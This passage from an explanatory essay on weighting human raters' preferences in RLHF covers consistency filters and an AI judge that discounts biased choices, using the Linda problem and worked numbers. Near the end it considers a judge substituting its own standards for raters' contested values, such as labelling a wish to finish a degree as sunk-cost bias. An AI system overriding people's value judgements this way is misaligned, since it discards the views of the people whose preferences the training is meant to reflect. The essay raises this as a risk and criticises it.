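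The flips don't show that the remaining raters were right. A rater who gives every request at least 95 can't contradict herself by 15 points, but one who uses the middle of the scale easily can. So the filter may remove lenient people partly because of where their ratings fall, not because their views are less real. Using confidence ratings to discard unsure choices caused a similar problem with lotteries, because it mainly removed the choices of people who had accepted a risk. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency improves reward models.

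Consistency tests also miss stable misunderstandings. Suppose the instructions ask which answer is more helpful, and one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Each may repeat their own ratings a month later, even if the order or wording changes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have this limitation, and suggest interviewing raters or checking statistically whether different groups treat an item differently.

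Raters can also hold false beliefs about the answers themselves. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure colds will consistently prefer the answer that recommends them, just as a shopper who wrongly thinks Bayer works better will keep buying it. A researcher would have to ask her what she believes about antibiotics to discover the mistake.

### Giving less weight to biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep every rating but let β vary. One of their examples is the Linda problem, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist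 bank teller is also a bank teller.

In Horter and colleagues' method, an AI judge estimates the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a bias. The reliability of that choice is then

β = logistic(*k*(θ − *D*))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with a 30% chance of being biased therefore got a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance got 0.05.

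The experiments involved no human raters. Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that tempt people into well-known errors, and created three comparisons favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. On the larger set of questions, a language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8%, and other fixed values did no better, as expected from the formula. When the judge adjusted β, the model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time.

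### When the judge already knows the answer

The method could flag either the question or the rater's choice, and the difference is crucial. Suppose four people rate the Linda problem. Three pick the biased answer and one picks the sound one. The total β behind each answer determines which gets the higher score:

| What the judge flags | Total β for the biased answer | Total β for the sound answer | Score of the sound answer minus the biased one |
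|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| The whole question | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 | −11.0 |
| Only the biased choices | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.7 |

Flagging the whole question lowers every β equally, so the three raters still outweigh the one. It even widens the gap between the two answers' scores, because under the formula a three-to-one split among unreliable raters implies a very large difference. In practice, a low β also makes a comparison count for less in training, so the scores may never move that far apart, but nothing shifts them toward the answer the one rater preferred.

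Flagging only the biased choices makes the sound answer win by 0.9 to 0.3. But the judge first had to identify which answer was biased. If it had mistakenly flagged the one sound choice instead, the biased answer would have won by 2.7 to 0.1.

Horter and colleagues found the same pattern on their smaller set of questions. The trained model gave the sound answer 54.6% of the time when the judge's score reflected the rater's choice, but 9.4% when the score reflected only how likely a question was to provoke bias, about the same as with a fixed β. They see this as a reason to judge the choice, because flagging whole questions also discounts people who avoided the bias.

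The five markers have the same limit as flags on whole questions, because they describe the circumstances of a choice, not its content. A developer can use them to identify that ratings of long medical answers are doubtful, but not to determine which raters were right. This can still be useful when other ratings are better. If people can easily check short medical answers, giving those comparisons more weight may train the reward model to favour accuracy, and it may then score long answers better too. Horter and colleagues' experiment could not show such a benefit, because all its questions were meant to provoke bias.

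Their results also depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. On the larger set, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point. The method also required someone to know the sound answers for 20 examples of each bias, which the researchers used to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts.

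This does no harm for checkable facts. Probability theory determines the answer to the Linda problem regardless of people's impressions of Linda, and a rater who understood it would presumably prefer the correct answer. But raters may be unnecessary when a developer has the right answers. Lambert describes how developers automatically create comparisons in mathematics by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. An AI judge is more useful for facts that could be checked but haven't been.

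When values are contested, the judge may replace the raters' standards with its own. Suppose a man asks whether to finish a degree he has stopped enjoying after three years. Three raters prefer an answer encouraging him to finish, and one prefers an answer telling him to leave. The three may think there is value in finishing what one starts, but a judge might attribute their preference to the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something only because of what one has already put into it, and set β to 0.1 for them and 0.9 for the other rater. The numbers are then the same as in the last row of the table, and the reward model learns to favour telling people like him to leave.

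Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism and respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem but a weaker one elsewhere. For example, they list people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains as a pattern that may distort ratings, but economists still disagree about how much of that pattern is a mistake.

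AI judges can also be poor at predicting what people want when there is no right answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge that saw users' personal details predicted their strong preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time. It favoured personalised answers much more often than the users did. A developer who used this judge to set β might have discounted many people's sound judgements about answers to their own questions.

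Limiting the judge to questions about what raters understood would be safer. In the degree example, it could check whether the three raters noticed that another year would cost the man $20,000. If they had missed this, the developer could point it out and let them choose again. If they still preferred the encouraging answer, the check would give the developer no reason to lower the raters' β.
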